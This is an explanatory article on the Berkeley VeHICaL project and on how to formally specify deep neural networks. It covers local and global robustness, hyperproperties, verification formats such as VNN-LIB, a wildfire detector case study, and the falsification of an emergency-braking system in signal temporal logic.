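# VeHICaL and the formal specification of deep neural networks

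## What was VeHICaL, and why did its researchers turn to specifications?

VeHICaL was a research project on machines that share control with people, such as cars with driver assistance and drones with a remote operator. The name is short for Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the work from September 2016, and the University of California, Berkeley, led it. (Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, is a separate thing with an unluckily similar name.)

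The project promised proofs of good behaviour, which require a formal specification. This is a mathematically exact statement of what a system must or must not do, which an algorithm can check. Writing a good one is hard for a computer chip, and harder when part of the system is a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples. In 2018, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues at Berkeley, surveyed what people had so far managed to specify about such networks. The group had some funding from VeHICaL.

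### The project

The grant provided $4.6 million over five years for seven lead researchers, according to the TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). Five were at Berkeley: Sanjit Seshia, who led the project, Thomas Griffiths, Claire Tomlin, S. Shankar Sastry and Ruzena Bajcsy. Richard Murray was at Caltech and Cynthia Sturton at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Bjoern Hartmann of Berkeley had joined by 2018, and Griffiths later moved to Princeton.

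Sources give different end dates for the VeHICaL award. The Berkeley award's entry in an online archive for the field (Seshia, 2018, *CPS*) gives 31 August 2021, five years after the start. Grantome, a database of research grants, gives 31 August 2022 and lists Berkeley's share as $3.59 million, more than three quarters of the total. The latest date is on one of the project's own summary slides (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, *VeHICaL*), which gives the award period as September 2016 to August 2023. The five-year award therefore seems to have run for seven years.

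VeHICaL studied what its researchers called human cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical while a person works alongside it. Engineers had tended to design the automatic controller and the human interface separately. But even if a car's controller is sound and its dashboard clear, the moment when the car hands control back to a distracted driver may be dangerous. The researchers therefore planned to design the controller and interface together, from common models and with guarantees for the combination. As Seshia describes the plan, the requirements would cover the controller, the user interface, privacy, and the logic that switches control between person and machine.

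The project had four lines of work: mathematical languages for modelling such systems; computational methods for learning, verification and control; the design of sensors and interfaces; and trials on semi-autonomous ground and air vehicles. By October 2018 the first line was called "Specification and Modeling".

Some of the project's specifications did not involve neural networks. Murray's group worked on a program that decides when a car should change lanes. *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the slides from that year's annual meeting, lists what the group wanted to verify. The two hard requirements were that a lane change must not cause a collision and that the next lane must be faster. Two soft requirements concerned the number of lane changes in a given period and the time between them. The last requirement was some randomness, so that the car would seldom repeat the same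 sequence of decisions. These requirements are fairly easy to express mathematically because they concern positions, speeds, counts and times, which an engineer can name and measure.

The award's abstract does not mention neural networks. The project began to involve them through its work on perception, because a car that drives itself even part of the time has to recognise what is in front of it. In the 2018 slides, one slide out of about twenty covers perception by deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks). In a November 2019 overview by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues in *CPS*, seven of the twenty-five slides cover the topic, most of them about Scenic and VerifAI, two software tools for describing road scenes and searching them for failures.

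### S, E and Φ

Formal verification developed around circuits and conventional software, and the procedure is much the same everywhere. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it at the start. A program called a verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment in which the system operates, E; and the specification, Φ. It combines S and E and checks whether the combination satisfies Φ. It then returns either yes, ideally with a proof, or no, normally with a counterexample, which is a particular run that violates Φ.

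The 2018 survey uses automatic emergency braking as its example. A camera at the front of the car takes pictures, and a neural network picks out the objects in them. A controller reads the network's output and adjusts the steering and throttle. The car moves, the camera takes a picture from the new position, and the loop starts again. Here S is the car with its camera, network and controller, and E is the road with its other vehicles and pedestrians. Φ might be the property that the car keeps at least a minimum distance from everything around it whenever it is moving.

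A trace records the car's position and speed, the network's output, and the distance to the nearest obstacle at each moment of a run. A counterexample is a trace in which that distance falls below the minimum while the car is still moving.

Either answer is only as good as the inputs behind it. If E contains no cyclists, a proof gives no assurance about cyclists, and a car that never moves satisfies this Φ. Seshia and colleagues begin the 2018 survey with the same concern. Researchers had started to verify neural networks in earnest, but hardly anyone had written about which specifications to verify them against.

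### Why a pedestrian detector has no obvious Φ

The simplest kind of neural network is a function that takes an input x, here the pixels of a camera image, and returns an output y, here a label such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". In symbols, f_w(x) = y, where w is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine the function. Such a network has no memory, so each of its traces consists of only one input and its output.

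Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from m examples, each an image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and looks for the w that minimises

L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w).

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the network is on one example, and the sum averages this over all examples. R(w) penalises complicated choices of w, and the positive number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

L is exact and a computer can evaluate it, but it is inadequate as a specification because it is an average over images that somebody has already labelled. A network can do very well on L and still miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and L does not cover images outside the training set. Seshia and colleagues point to a more general mismatch in the 2017 paper. Formal methods typically state goals as conditions that either hold or fail, while machine learning states them as costs or rewards.

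By comparison, the specification Φ for a program that sorts a list fits in one line: for every input list, the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same items as the input. A verifier can check any output against Φ without knowing how the program sorted the list.

For the detector, the specification would be that, for every image x, f_w(x) is "pedestrian" exactly when x shows a pedestrian. But "shows a pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels. A definition would have to include a woman in a raincoat, half hidden by a van at dusk, but exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Anyone who could write the condition in a form that an algorithm can check would already have a perfect, though possibly slow, pedestrian detector and would not need the network.

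Defining a pedestrian instead as whatever a panel of people agrees to call one would not help a verifier, which would need the panel's judgment on every possible image. The definition does work for single images, and labelled data sets are made in more or less this way.

The 2018 survey calls a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" for a perceptual task that mimics human perception. The 2017 paper says it may be impossible when the task amounts to a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. Neither paper proves that such a specification is impossible, so the hedging seems right. Both give a strong reason to expect attempts to fail, and no example of one that succeeded.

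The difficulty of writing a specification comes from the task. A neural network that has learned to sort lists has the same one-line specification Φ as any other sorting program, however opaque its weights are.

### One of five challenges

Seshia and Sastry were aware of the problem before VeHICaL began. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* first appeared in July 2016, two months before the award started, as a white paper for a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safety and control for AI. The October 2017 revision lists the VeHICaL award among its funders and specification as the second of five challenges.

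The first is modelling the environment. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. The usual remedy is to use an environment model E that allows more behaviour than can occur, but here that would overwhelm engineers with false alarms. Human drivers add to the difficulty because any model of them, whether an engineer writes it or learns it from data, is itself uncertain.

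The third challenge is modelling a system that learns. A network is difficult to describe compactly even after training has stopped, and one that keeps learning may no longer be the network that the verifier checked. The fourth challenge is building computational engines. Verification of circuits and software grew rapidly because general-purpose solvers became fast, and learning systems need comparable tools for training, testing and proof. These tools would also have to calculate how safe a system is or how likely an outcome is, while the older ones return only yes or no. The fifth challenge is to design systems that are correct by construction, so that verification is part of building them.

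Specification differs from the other four challenges because a faster solver or a better model of traffic is of little use without a Φ to check. The 2017 paper's account of how to design a learning component, the fifth challenge, has to assume that someone has solved the second, specification. Seshia and colleagues' way around this was to specify the whole car rather than the network.

Seshia (2021), one of the list's makers, still used the same five items, under slightly different names, in the workshop talk *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

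### The 2018 survey

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* grew out of discussions among its nine authors, all at Berkeley, in early 2018. An early version appeared as a Berkeley technical report that May. The final version followed in October at ATVA, the International Symposium on Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis.

It would be a stretch to credit VeHICaL alone with the paper. The acknowledgments also list two other NSF projects, NSF graduate fellowships, the US defence research agency DARPA, the Berkeley Deep Drive programme and Toyota as funders. The paper concerns VeHICaL's second interest, learning components, and does not cover human operators or their interfaces, which the project was set up to study.

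Seshia and colleagues aimed only to provide "an initial foundation" for reasoning about what networks should do. Researchers who designed, attacked or verified networks had all relied on some notion of correct behaviour, often without stating it. Seshia and colleagues collected these notions and classified them in two ways. The first classification, by meaning, has ten headings, which range from stability under small changes to the input to fairness between loan applicants. They warn that these headings overlap. An eleventh part covers how to connect a requirement on the whole system with one on the network inside it. The second classification, by traces, depends on whether a single trace is enough to show a violation or two or more must be compared.

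The paper also proposes uses for specifications besides proof. Engineers can retrain a network on counterexamples to a specification, or include the specification in the loss function that training minimises. They can also use a specification to record their design assumptions, so that whoever runs the larger system knows when those assumptions stop holding.

The survey first distinguishes four ways systems use neural networks, and the problem of finding a specification Φ is different for each.

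In the emergency-braking system, the network handles perception inside a control loop. The network has no obvious specification, but the car does, and that gives the network's designer some context. In end-to-end control, one network does everything from sensor data to driving commands. The survey cites an experimental self-driving system from the chip maker Nvidia as an example. Such a network has no intermediate "pedestrian" label to define, but the specification can still require the car to keep a minimum distance.

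Networks that make stand-alone decisions, such as which loan applications to approve, are harder to specify because the network is the entire system under analysis. There is no surrounding controller or vehicle whose behaviour an engineer could specify instead, so any requirement has to be about applications and decisions. For example, an engineer could require that a higher income should never count against an applicant.

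Learned programs, such as networks trained to sort arrays or process strings, are the easiest of the four to specify, because their specifications resemble those that software engineers already write for ordinary code. Beyond its four cases, the survey also mentions networks with memory and networks that learn by trial and error from rewards. The trace of a network with memory, like the car's, is a whole sequence rather than a single input and output.

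## What can be specified about a neural network on its own?

An engineer can specify some properties of a pedestrian detector even though nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian. For example, the label should not change if the image gets slightly brighter. This is a component-level specification, which covers the neural network alone and mentions only its inputs and outputs. Most of the component-level properties that Seshia and colleagues collected in 2018 describe how the network's outputs for different inputs should relate to each other. People can write these properties down even for tasks like vision because they don't define which output is correct.

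The formulas below write f for the network, without the weights w, because training is over and the weights stay fixed.

### Local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Local robustness rules out such examples around one chosen input x. If y is the correct label for x, the property is

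for every change δ with μ(δ) < β: f(x + δ) = y.

Here μ measures the size of a change, for example as the largest change to any single pixel, and β is the limit. For a particular photograph of a pedestrian, the property might require the output to stay "pedestrian" as long as every pixel changes by less than 1%.

The survey's formula is more general: it also restricts δ to a set of allowed changes and lets the engineer name the outputs to avoid, since it may matter only that a stop sign is never classified as a speed-limit sign. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), which VeHICaL helped to fund, reduces such definitions to three choices: which altered inputs are admissible, how far they may lie from the original, and what change in behaviour counts as a failure. Calling a network "robust" therefore means little without specifying all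 three.

For example, suppose a classifier takes a number x from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 when x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Let β be 0.1. At x = 0.7, the altered inputs lie between 0.6 and 0.8, where the output is 1, so the classifier is locally robust there. At x = 0.55, the altered inputs lie between 0.45 and 0.65. They include 0.48, for which the output is 0, so the classifier is not locally robust at 0.55.

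The classifier fails the test in the same way at every point strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. This is not necessarily a fault, because if 0.5 is the true boundary between the two classes, the classifier is right on every input even though it fails the test near the boundary.

### Global robustness

A proof of local robustness covers the surroundings of one input that somebody picked. Global robustness covers all inputs at once:

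for all x₁, x₂ with μ(x₁ − x₂) < β: f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂).

The sign ≈ means that two outputs are similar, by whatever definition the engineer chooses. For a classifier the obvious definition is "the same label", but that makes the property far too strong.

We can see why by going from 0 to 1 in the small example in twenty steps of 0.05. Each step is shorter than 0.1, so global robustness requires the same label at both ends of each step. The labels at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1 must therefore all be equal. But the classifier outputs 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the requirement fails at the step from 0.45 to 0.50, where the label changes.

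The same argument applies to any connected input space, which roughly means one that is in one piece. In such a space, a finite chain of inputs, each closer than β to the next, joins any two inputs a and b. The label must stay the same at every step, so f(a) = f(b), and f therefore gives every input the same label. A smaller β only makes the chain longer. With images, one can gradually fade a photograph of a pedestrian into a photograph of an empty road, and a useful detector has to change its answer somewhere along the way.

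Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) make the same point in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* for classifiers with real-valued inputs and any positive β, and conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That conclusion is too strong, because the chain breaks once the property exempts inputs near a boundary.

One way to make the exception is to use the network's confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines this as the gap between the score of the chosen label and the next highest score, and applies the property only to inputs where the gap is large enough. This excludes inputs near a boundary, where two scores are almost equal. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found that this can still be too strict, because it forbids a confident input from having any neighbour with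 a different label, even one the network is unsure about. Their weaker version requires two nearby inputs to share a label only when the network is confident about both, which suits a system that passes doubtful cases to a person.

Another way is to let the classifier give no prediction for some inputs. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes a variant in which two nearby inputs must have the same label unless the output for at least one of them is "no reliable prediction". The small classifier satisfies this if it outputs 0 below 0.45, 1 from 0.55 upwards, and no prediction in between. A classifier that never gives a prediction also satisfies it, so the engineer needs to limit how often the network may give none. In a car, someone must also decide what the brakes do when there is no prediction.

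If the outputs are scores, ≈ can instead mean "differ by at most a small amount". Small differences can add up along the chain, so the network need not be constant. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a tiny difference in scores may still flip the label. One can also drop the requirement that local robustness hold for all inputs and measure how often it fails, which the survey lists as adversarial frequency. If every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the small classifier's adversarial frequency is 20%.

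### Input-output relations, invariance and monotonicity

An input-output relation has the form that programmers have long used for ordinary code:

for every x, with y = f(x): if P(x), then Q(x, y).

A standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. The networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score, and the property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1500 if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. P is easy to write here because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, whereas for a camera image it would have to describe pixels. Local robustness also fits this form: P(x′) holds when x′ is close to the chosen photograph, and Q holds when the label is "pedestrian".

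For semantic invariance, the engineer divides the inputs into groups X₁, X₂, … whose members mean the same thing for the task, and requires one answer per group:

for every i and all x, x′ in Xᵢ: f(x) = f(x′).

A network that detects cars should still detect a car that moves left in the picture or appears slightly larger. Chaining such changes does no harm here, because the engineer wants the same answer for every image in a group. The hard part is deciding where a group ends, for example how small a car can get before it no longer counts as visible.

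Monotonicity applies when some inputs rank above others:

for all x₁, x₂: if x₁ ⪯ x₂, then f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂).

An example of monotonicity is the rule that a higher income should never count against a loan applicant. The rule applies only to pairs of applicants who differ in income alone, so it does not cover a pair in which the applicant with the higher income also has larger debts. The small classifier is monotone on its whole range, although it is not globally robust.

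Seshia and colleagues discuss several other kinds of property more briefly. The three types of fairness in the table also appear in a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021).

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence decisions | Individual: similar applicants get similar answers. Group: men and women have the same approval rate. Counterfactual: the decision would be the same if the applicant's sex were different |
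| Distributional assumptions | Inputs in use follow the same probability distribution as the training examples | Night-time images are as common on the road as they were in training |
| Test coverage | The tests exercise enough of the network | Each neuron is active in at least one test |
| Temporal properties | The outputs of a network with memory follow a rule over time | After reporting an obstacle, the network keeps reporting it until it leaves the view |
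| Properties of the training algorithm | The training program computes what it should, whichever network results | Its estimates of the gradient, which tells it how to adjust the weights, are correct on average |

### Properties that compare two runs

In the survey's second classification, local robustness at 0.55 is a trace property, meaning that a single trace can violate it. The required output, 1, is known in advance, so the trace "input 0.48, output 0" is enough to violate the property.

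Global robustness, by contrast, requires comparing pairs of inputs and outputs. "Input 0.48, output 0" and "input 0.55, output 1" are each acceptable alone, but together they violate the property. Properties that need such a comparison are called hyperproperties, and they include monotonicity, semantic invariance and individual fairness. Group fairness is also a hyperproperty, but it concerns probabilities over a whole population, so comparing two traces is not enough to check it.

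When a property involves only two traces of a network f, we can express it as a property of single traces of a larger network, F(x₁, x₂) = (f(x₁), f(x₂)), which consists of two copies of f side by side. Global robustness of f then becomes an ordinary input-output relation for F: if x₁ and x₂ are close, the two outputs are similar. Any tool that can check such relations can, in principle, check this one, so Seshia and colleagues write that two-trace properties are "in theory" not much harder to verify than ordinary ones.

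Global robustness has been much harder to verify in practice than local robustness. Athavale and colleagues report that tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, while the best earlier tool for confidence-based global robustness handled 15. These are ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier may have to consider both cases for each neuron, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations, and two copies of the network can produce 2²ⁿ. The inputs also range over the whole input space instead of a small neighbourhood, so the verifier has to consider both cases for more of the neurons.

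Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons by tracking the difference between the two copies of the network as well as the copies themselves. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Its sum can be anything from 0 to 2 in either copy, so bounding the copies separately allows a difference of up to 2. But if each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, the sums differ by at most 0.2. TwoSafe carries this tighter bound from layer to layer.

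### What verification tools accept

Formal logic can express many properties of neural networks. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) uses a single formal language to express robustness, a form of fairness, correct sorting and the equivalence of two networks. Bollig also proves that, for ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide whether any given statement in that language is true, though it may take far too long.

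The tools in use have accepted much less. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, observe that research still concentrates on local robustness, which remains well defined when nobody can specify the task itself. The standard file format for properties, VNN-LIB, grew up around it. The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, uses this format. As Alberti and colleagues describe version 1.0, a property amounts to

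for every x, with y = f(x): if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, then cⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every j, and y_p ≤ y_k for every k in K.

In words, when each input number is within fixed limits, the property restricts the output numbers or compares them with each other. Local robustness fits this form easily, with the limits set around one photograph, but global robustness does not fit because the formula has only one x and one network.

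CAISAR, an open-source platform for specifying and checking properties, works around this. Users write the property in a richer language, and CAISAR builds part of it into a new, larger network that existing verifiers can read. Users can express more properties this way, but the properties can still be hard to check. Alberti and colleagues tried two properties that each involve two networks. The first was about feeding one network's output into the other. Two verifiers timed out after an hour, and a third, maraboupy, reported that the property was false. That result may be wrong, because maraboupy had also reported counterexamples to three ACAS Xu properties that should have none. The second property was that two networks always give nearly the same output, and every verifier timed out on it.

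*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lifts the format's main restrictions by allowing a property to mention several networks and to declare that one is an exact copy of another. For the small classifier, an engineer can declare f and a copy, require that their inputs differ by less than 0.1, and ask for a case where the outputs differ. The inputs 0.48 and 0.55 would be a valid answer. In version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into one network file, which did not record that the two halves were identical. Declaring the copies lets the verifier reuse results about one for the other.

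Version 2.0 also lets properties refer to neurons inside the network and defines exactly what every property means, including whether the numbers are real numbers or the rounded ones computers use. It can't express probabilities, so it can't express group fairness. Developers can also declare that their verifier accepts only one network at a time, which lets them adopt the format without supporting its main new feature. Roy and colleagues expected VNN-COMP 2026 to include problems in the new format.

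### A wildfire detector

The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is an example of what an industrial team can do with these methods. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) studied an airborne system that looks for new fires with an infrared camera. One network picks out suspicious patches, and another, f, gives each patch a score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

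The team wanted a stronger fire signal never to lower the score. They took a real background b without a fire, added an artificial fire signal t, and multiplied the signal by a strength α:

for every α from 1 to 2: f(b + αt) ≥ f(b + t).

This is weaker than full monotonicity, since the score may rise and then fall as long as it never drops below its starting value. But the team can compute the starting value beforehand, so the property needs only one trace.

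Each patch has 1,250 pixel values, and limits on individual pixels cannot express "the same fire, but brighter". Refaeli and colleagues therefore put an extra layer in front of the network. It takes α as its only input and produces the picture b + αt. The verifier then checks a network with a single input between 1 and 2, which even the old format can describe.

Of 2,011 such checks, 1,134 ended in a proof and 877 in a counterexample, all within five minutes. A counterexample shows only that the score fell below its starting value, perhaps by very little. The score may still have been above τ, so the 44% failure rate does not mean that the fire detector would fail that often. The team uses the counterexamples to choose new training data.

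The other property concerned blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the camera's optics spread its light over a square of five by five pixels, slightly differently in each camera. The score had to stay at or above τ for every position within the central pixel, every plausible amount of blur and every fire strength in a given range. Here a counterexample means that the detector would miss a fire. The verifier proved 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and ran out of time in 1,251, with a limit of four hours each. (These add up to 2,011, although the description of the set-up gives 1,698.)

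The blur proofs also assume that a small network accurately imitates the manufacturer's formula for blur. Refaeli and colleagues trained this network and placed it in front of the detector because the formula was too complicated for the verifier. In tests, the imitation's error stayed below the camera's noise, but they have not yet verified the imitation.

### A second network as the specification

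Four years earlier, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed using a network as part of the specification itself. Suppose f drives a car and should slow down at stop signs. Instead of defining a stop sign in pixels, the engineer trains another network, g, to recognise one, and requires:

for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

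A verifier can check this property because it involves only the inputs and outputs of two networks. Xie and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which f had to recognise whatever g recognised, on tiny networks with at most 12 neurons per hidden layer. Every network passed for traffic signs in 16-by-16-pixel images, which they attribute to the low resolution. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in all but one case, where it ran out of time.

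The main weakness is that a proof shows only that f agrees with g. If g fails to detect a stop sign half hidden by a branch, the property places no constraint on f for that image, and if g never outputs "yes", every f satisfies the property. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is sensible, but proving g correct would still require a definition of a stop sign.

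## Why specify the whole system instead of the network?

An engineer can require that a car not hit anything, even without a definition of a stop sign or a pedestrian. This requirement is a system-level specification because it covers the whole car, including its network, brakes and controller. The Berkeley researchers argued that the system-level specification should come first, and then used it to build a search method to find the network errors that cause crashes.

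### The argument

Nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian detector should recognise, but the purpose of the car that uses it is often much easier to state. In the 2017 paper, Seshia and colleagues use the rule that a moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object, and point out that this rule can be stated without mentioning machine learning.

A rule about keeping clear of pedestrians still involves pedestrians, but it needs only their positions. In a simulation, the engineer has placed every object and can measure the distance to a pedestrian without anyone having to recognise one in an image. On a real road, nobody has these positions, so the car has to estimate them with the same sensors that are in doubt.

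Another reason to specify the whole system is that many of a network's errors are harmless. If a detector mistakes a van for a lorry, the car should still brake in the same way. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, give the example of a network that misses a car too far away to be a hazard. A tool that checks only the network counts this error the same as missing a car just ahead. They conclude that engineers should use the requirement on the whole system to decide which errors matter. They want engineers to give priority to errors that could arise naturally and do harm, without ignoring tiny, artificial changes to pixels, which an attacker might exploit.

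Seshia and colleagues believe that specifying the whole system is easier "in many if not most cases", but they support this with an example rather than a survey. In the example, a car must keep a minimum distance from other objects, which the group's papers variously set at five metres, two metres and zero. A car that had to stay five metres from everything while moving could not park or overtake, and one that only had to avoid contact could pass a cyclist with a centimetre to spare. A system-level specification is easy to write down, but a good one still takes work. Some networks also have no larger machine around them to specify, such as one that decides on loan applications by itself.

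### How much the claim has changed

Seshia and colleagues made the strong form of the claim in 2017, writing that "formally specifying the behavior of an AI/ML component may be unnecessary". They added that a specification of the network's inputs and outputs is still useful for testing it, but thought an approximate one would be enough. They suggested that algorithms could infer it from examples of the network's behaviour, a technique called specification mining.

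In their 2018 survey of specifications for neural networks, Seshia and colleagues take a milder position. They still doubt that anyone can fully specify human-like perception, but they want to connect the requirement on the car with requirements on the network. One reason is that engineers usually verify a large system by checking its parts separately, which requires a specification for each part.

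The survey's proposed connection is a property called semantic robustness, which compares scenes instead of pixels. A scene description s lists things like the positions of cars and the brightness, and a rendering procedure R turns it into an image R(s). The set of all such descriptions is the semantic feature space. The property is

for all scenes s, s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

This rules out changes that make no sense on a road, such as altering a few scattered pixels. But the chain argument against global robustness still applies, because a car in the scene can move away a little at a time until it is out of view.

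By 2022 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had also moved to the milder form. They advised engineers to specify the whole system first and then derive constraints on the network to serve as its specification. In the 2018 survey, Seshia and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that such constraints help engineers choose which inputs to search for failures but do not specify the network. The weaker claim fits the braking example better, because the constraints derived there identify which images are worth testing but do not define the right answer for any of them.

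### The braking requirement in signal temporal logic

To check a requirement on the car automatically, engineers need a language for statements about quantities that change over time. The group used signal temporal logic (STL), in which the 2018 survey's braking requirement is

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

G ("globally") means that the statement in brackets must hold at every moment of the run. The autonomous vehicle (AV) is at position x_AV, and an object in its environment is at x_env. The function dist gives the distance between the two, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then", so the distance requirement applies only when the vehicle is moving.

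STL also has F for "at some moment" and U for "until", and an engineer can attach a time interval to each operator. With time in seconds, G_[0,60] covers the first minute of a run. The formula G [obstacle near ⇒ F_[0,0.5] braking] requires that whenever an obstacle is near, the car be braking at some moment within the next half second.

STL assigns a number to how clearly a trace satisfies or violates a formula. The number is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The research papers call this "robustness", but "STL margin" is a safer name because the number doesn't measure a network's robustness to altered inputs.

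Suppose the car is moving throughout and must stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle. At each moment, the margin is the distance minus 5. For G, the margin of the whole run is the smallest of these margins, because one bad moment violates the requirement. If the distances at three successive moments are 12, 7 and 3 metres, the margins are 7, 2 and −2, and the run's margin is −2.

The other operators have similar rules. F takes the largest value over time, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so if "moving" means a speed v above zero, the full braking formula takes the larger of −v and dist − Δ at each moment. A car creeping along at 0.5 metres per second, 3 metres from an obstacle, has a margin of −0.5 instead of −2. Because the calculation compares metres per second with metres, the size of a margin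 can depend on the choice of units, although its sign does not.

The number is useful because it can guide a search. Suppose three simulated runs come within 9, 6 and 5.2 metres of an obstacle. All three satisfy the requirement, so a yes-or-no check gives the same result for all three. Their margins are 4, 1 and 0.2, so a search program would next try starting conditions similar to those of the third run. This search for a run that violates the specification is called falsification. The margin also brings formal methods closer to machine learning, which already works by minimizing a number.

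### Searching only where an error could matter

Falsification works well when a run depends on a few numbers, but a camera adds far too many. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1,000 × 600 × 3) different values, a number with more than four million digits. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) avoids searching all of these images by splitting the search between the car and the network. VeHICaL was one of several funders.

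Their method has five steps:

1. Replace the network with an imaginary classifier that is always right. The images no longer matter, so a run depends only on the car's starting speed and distance from the obstacle. Simulate many combinations and record those from which the car satisfies the specification.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations from which the car is safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the always-wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty.
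4. Search the images that belong to this region for ones that the real network misclassifies.
5. Run the full simulation, with the real network, on those images. If the car violates the specification, the search has found a counterexample for the whole system. Otherwise, revise the region and repeat the search until time runs out.

Outside the region of uncertainty, both imaginary classifiers lead to the same outcome. Either the car crashes even when the classifier is always right, so the fault is in another part of the system, or it stays safe even when the classifier is always wrong.

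A real network is right about some images and wrong about others, so it falls between these extremes. A detector that flickers between "car" and "no car" might make the brakes behave worse than one that never detects anything, and neither imaginary classifier covers this case. The two simulations alone therefore do not prove that network errors are harmless outside the region, though the region is still a sensible place to search first.

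For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues searched over scenes rather than individual pixels. They added a car to a picture of a desert road and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. Each of the three is a number from 0 to 1, so a scene is a point in a cube. The program chooses points that cover the cube more evenly than random ones would, turns each into a picture and runs the network on it to see whether it detects a car. The correct answer is known because the program put the car there.

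The program uses the results to build a simple map of where in the cube the network tends to fail. For two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, it used 1,000 points. On 300 further pictures, the map disagreed with AlexNet about 9% of the time and with Inception-v3 about 17%. These mistakes can waste effort or cause the program to miss a failure, but they cannot produce a false counterexample, because the last step uses the real network.

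### The AlexNet braking study

Dreossi and colleagues tried the whole method on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car started at 0 to 40 mph, with a stationary vehicle 0 to 60 metres ahead. A radar measured the distance up to 30 metres, and the system used the camera only beyond that. If the classifier reported a vehicle there, the system entered a warning mode, in which the driver was supposed to brake. If the driver did not, the system braked by itself.

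The specification was that the distance must always stay above zero. The margin of a run is therefore the smallest distance during it, and a margin of 9 means the car stopped 9 metres short.

AlexNet recognised cars in either lane fairly well but often missed a car in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training images contained few cars there. Because of this weakness, the researchers chose dark pictures with the car in the middle. They then moved the car sideways in two of them, to where AlexNet could recognise it, and left the speed and distance unchanged.

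| Starting speed | Starting distance | Car's place in the picture | STL margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Far left | 12.41 |

The comparisons at 27 and 31 mph are the best evidence in the study. Only the picture changed, and the crash disappeared, so the network's error made the difference. (A distance of −24.60 metres is impossible on a road. Presumably the simulated car carries on through the obstacle.)

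Other suspected failures turned out to be harmless. Starting at 28 mph and 50 metres from the obstacle gave a margin of 9.93, and 25 mph and 45 metres gave 7.67. At 24 mph and 35 metres the margin was 7.40, although the car started closer to the obstacle than in any of the crashes. It would have been hard to guess from the images alone which errors mattered.

Inception-v3 did better than AlexNet on these pictures, but the search found one error surrounded by correctly classified pictures. The misclassified picture showed a car 4.88 metres ahead. At that distance the system uses radar instead of the classifier, so the error had no effect on the system. A car starting at that distance at 4 mph or more would crash even with a perfect classifier. A test of the network alone would have counted this error as a failure like any other.

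These results support the claim that the surrounding system determines which errors matter. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous AlexNet is. A car travelling at 25 mph (about 11 m/s) can stop within the radar's 30 metres by braking gently, at about 2 m/s². The simulated car crashed anyway, which suggests that its braking system reacted late or weakly. A better controller might have made the same error harmless, which is a reason to study the whole car rather than blame the network alone.

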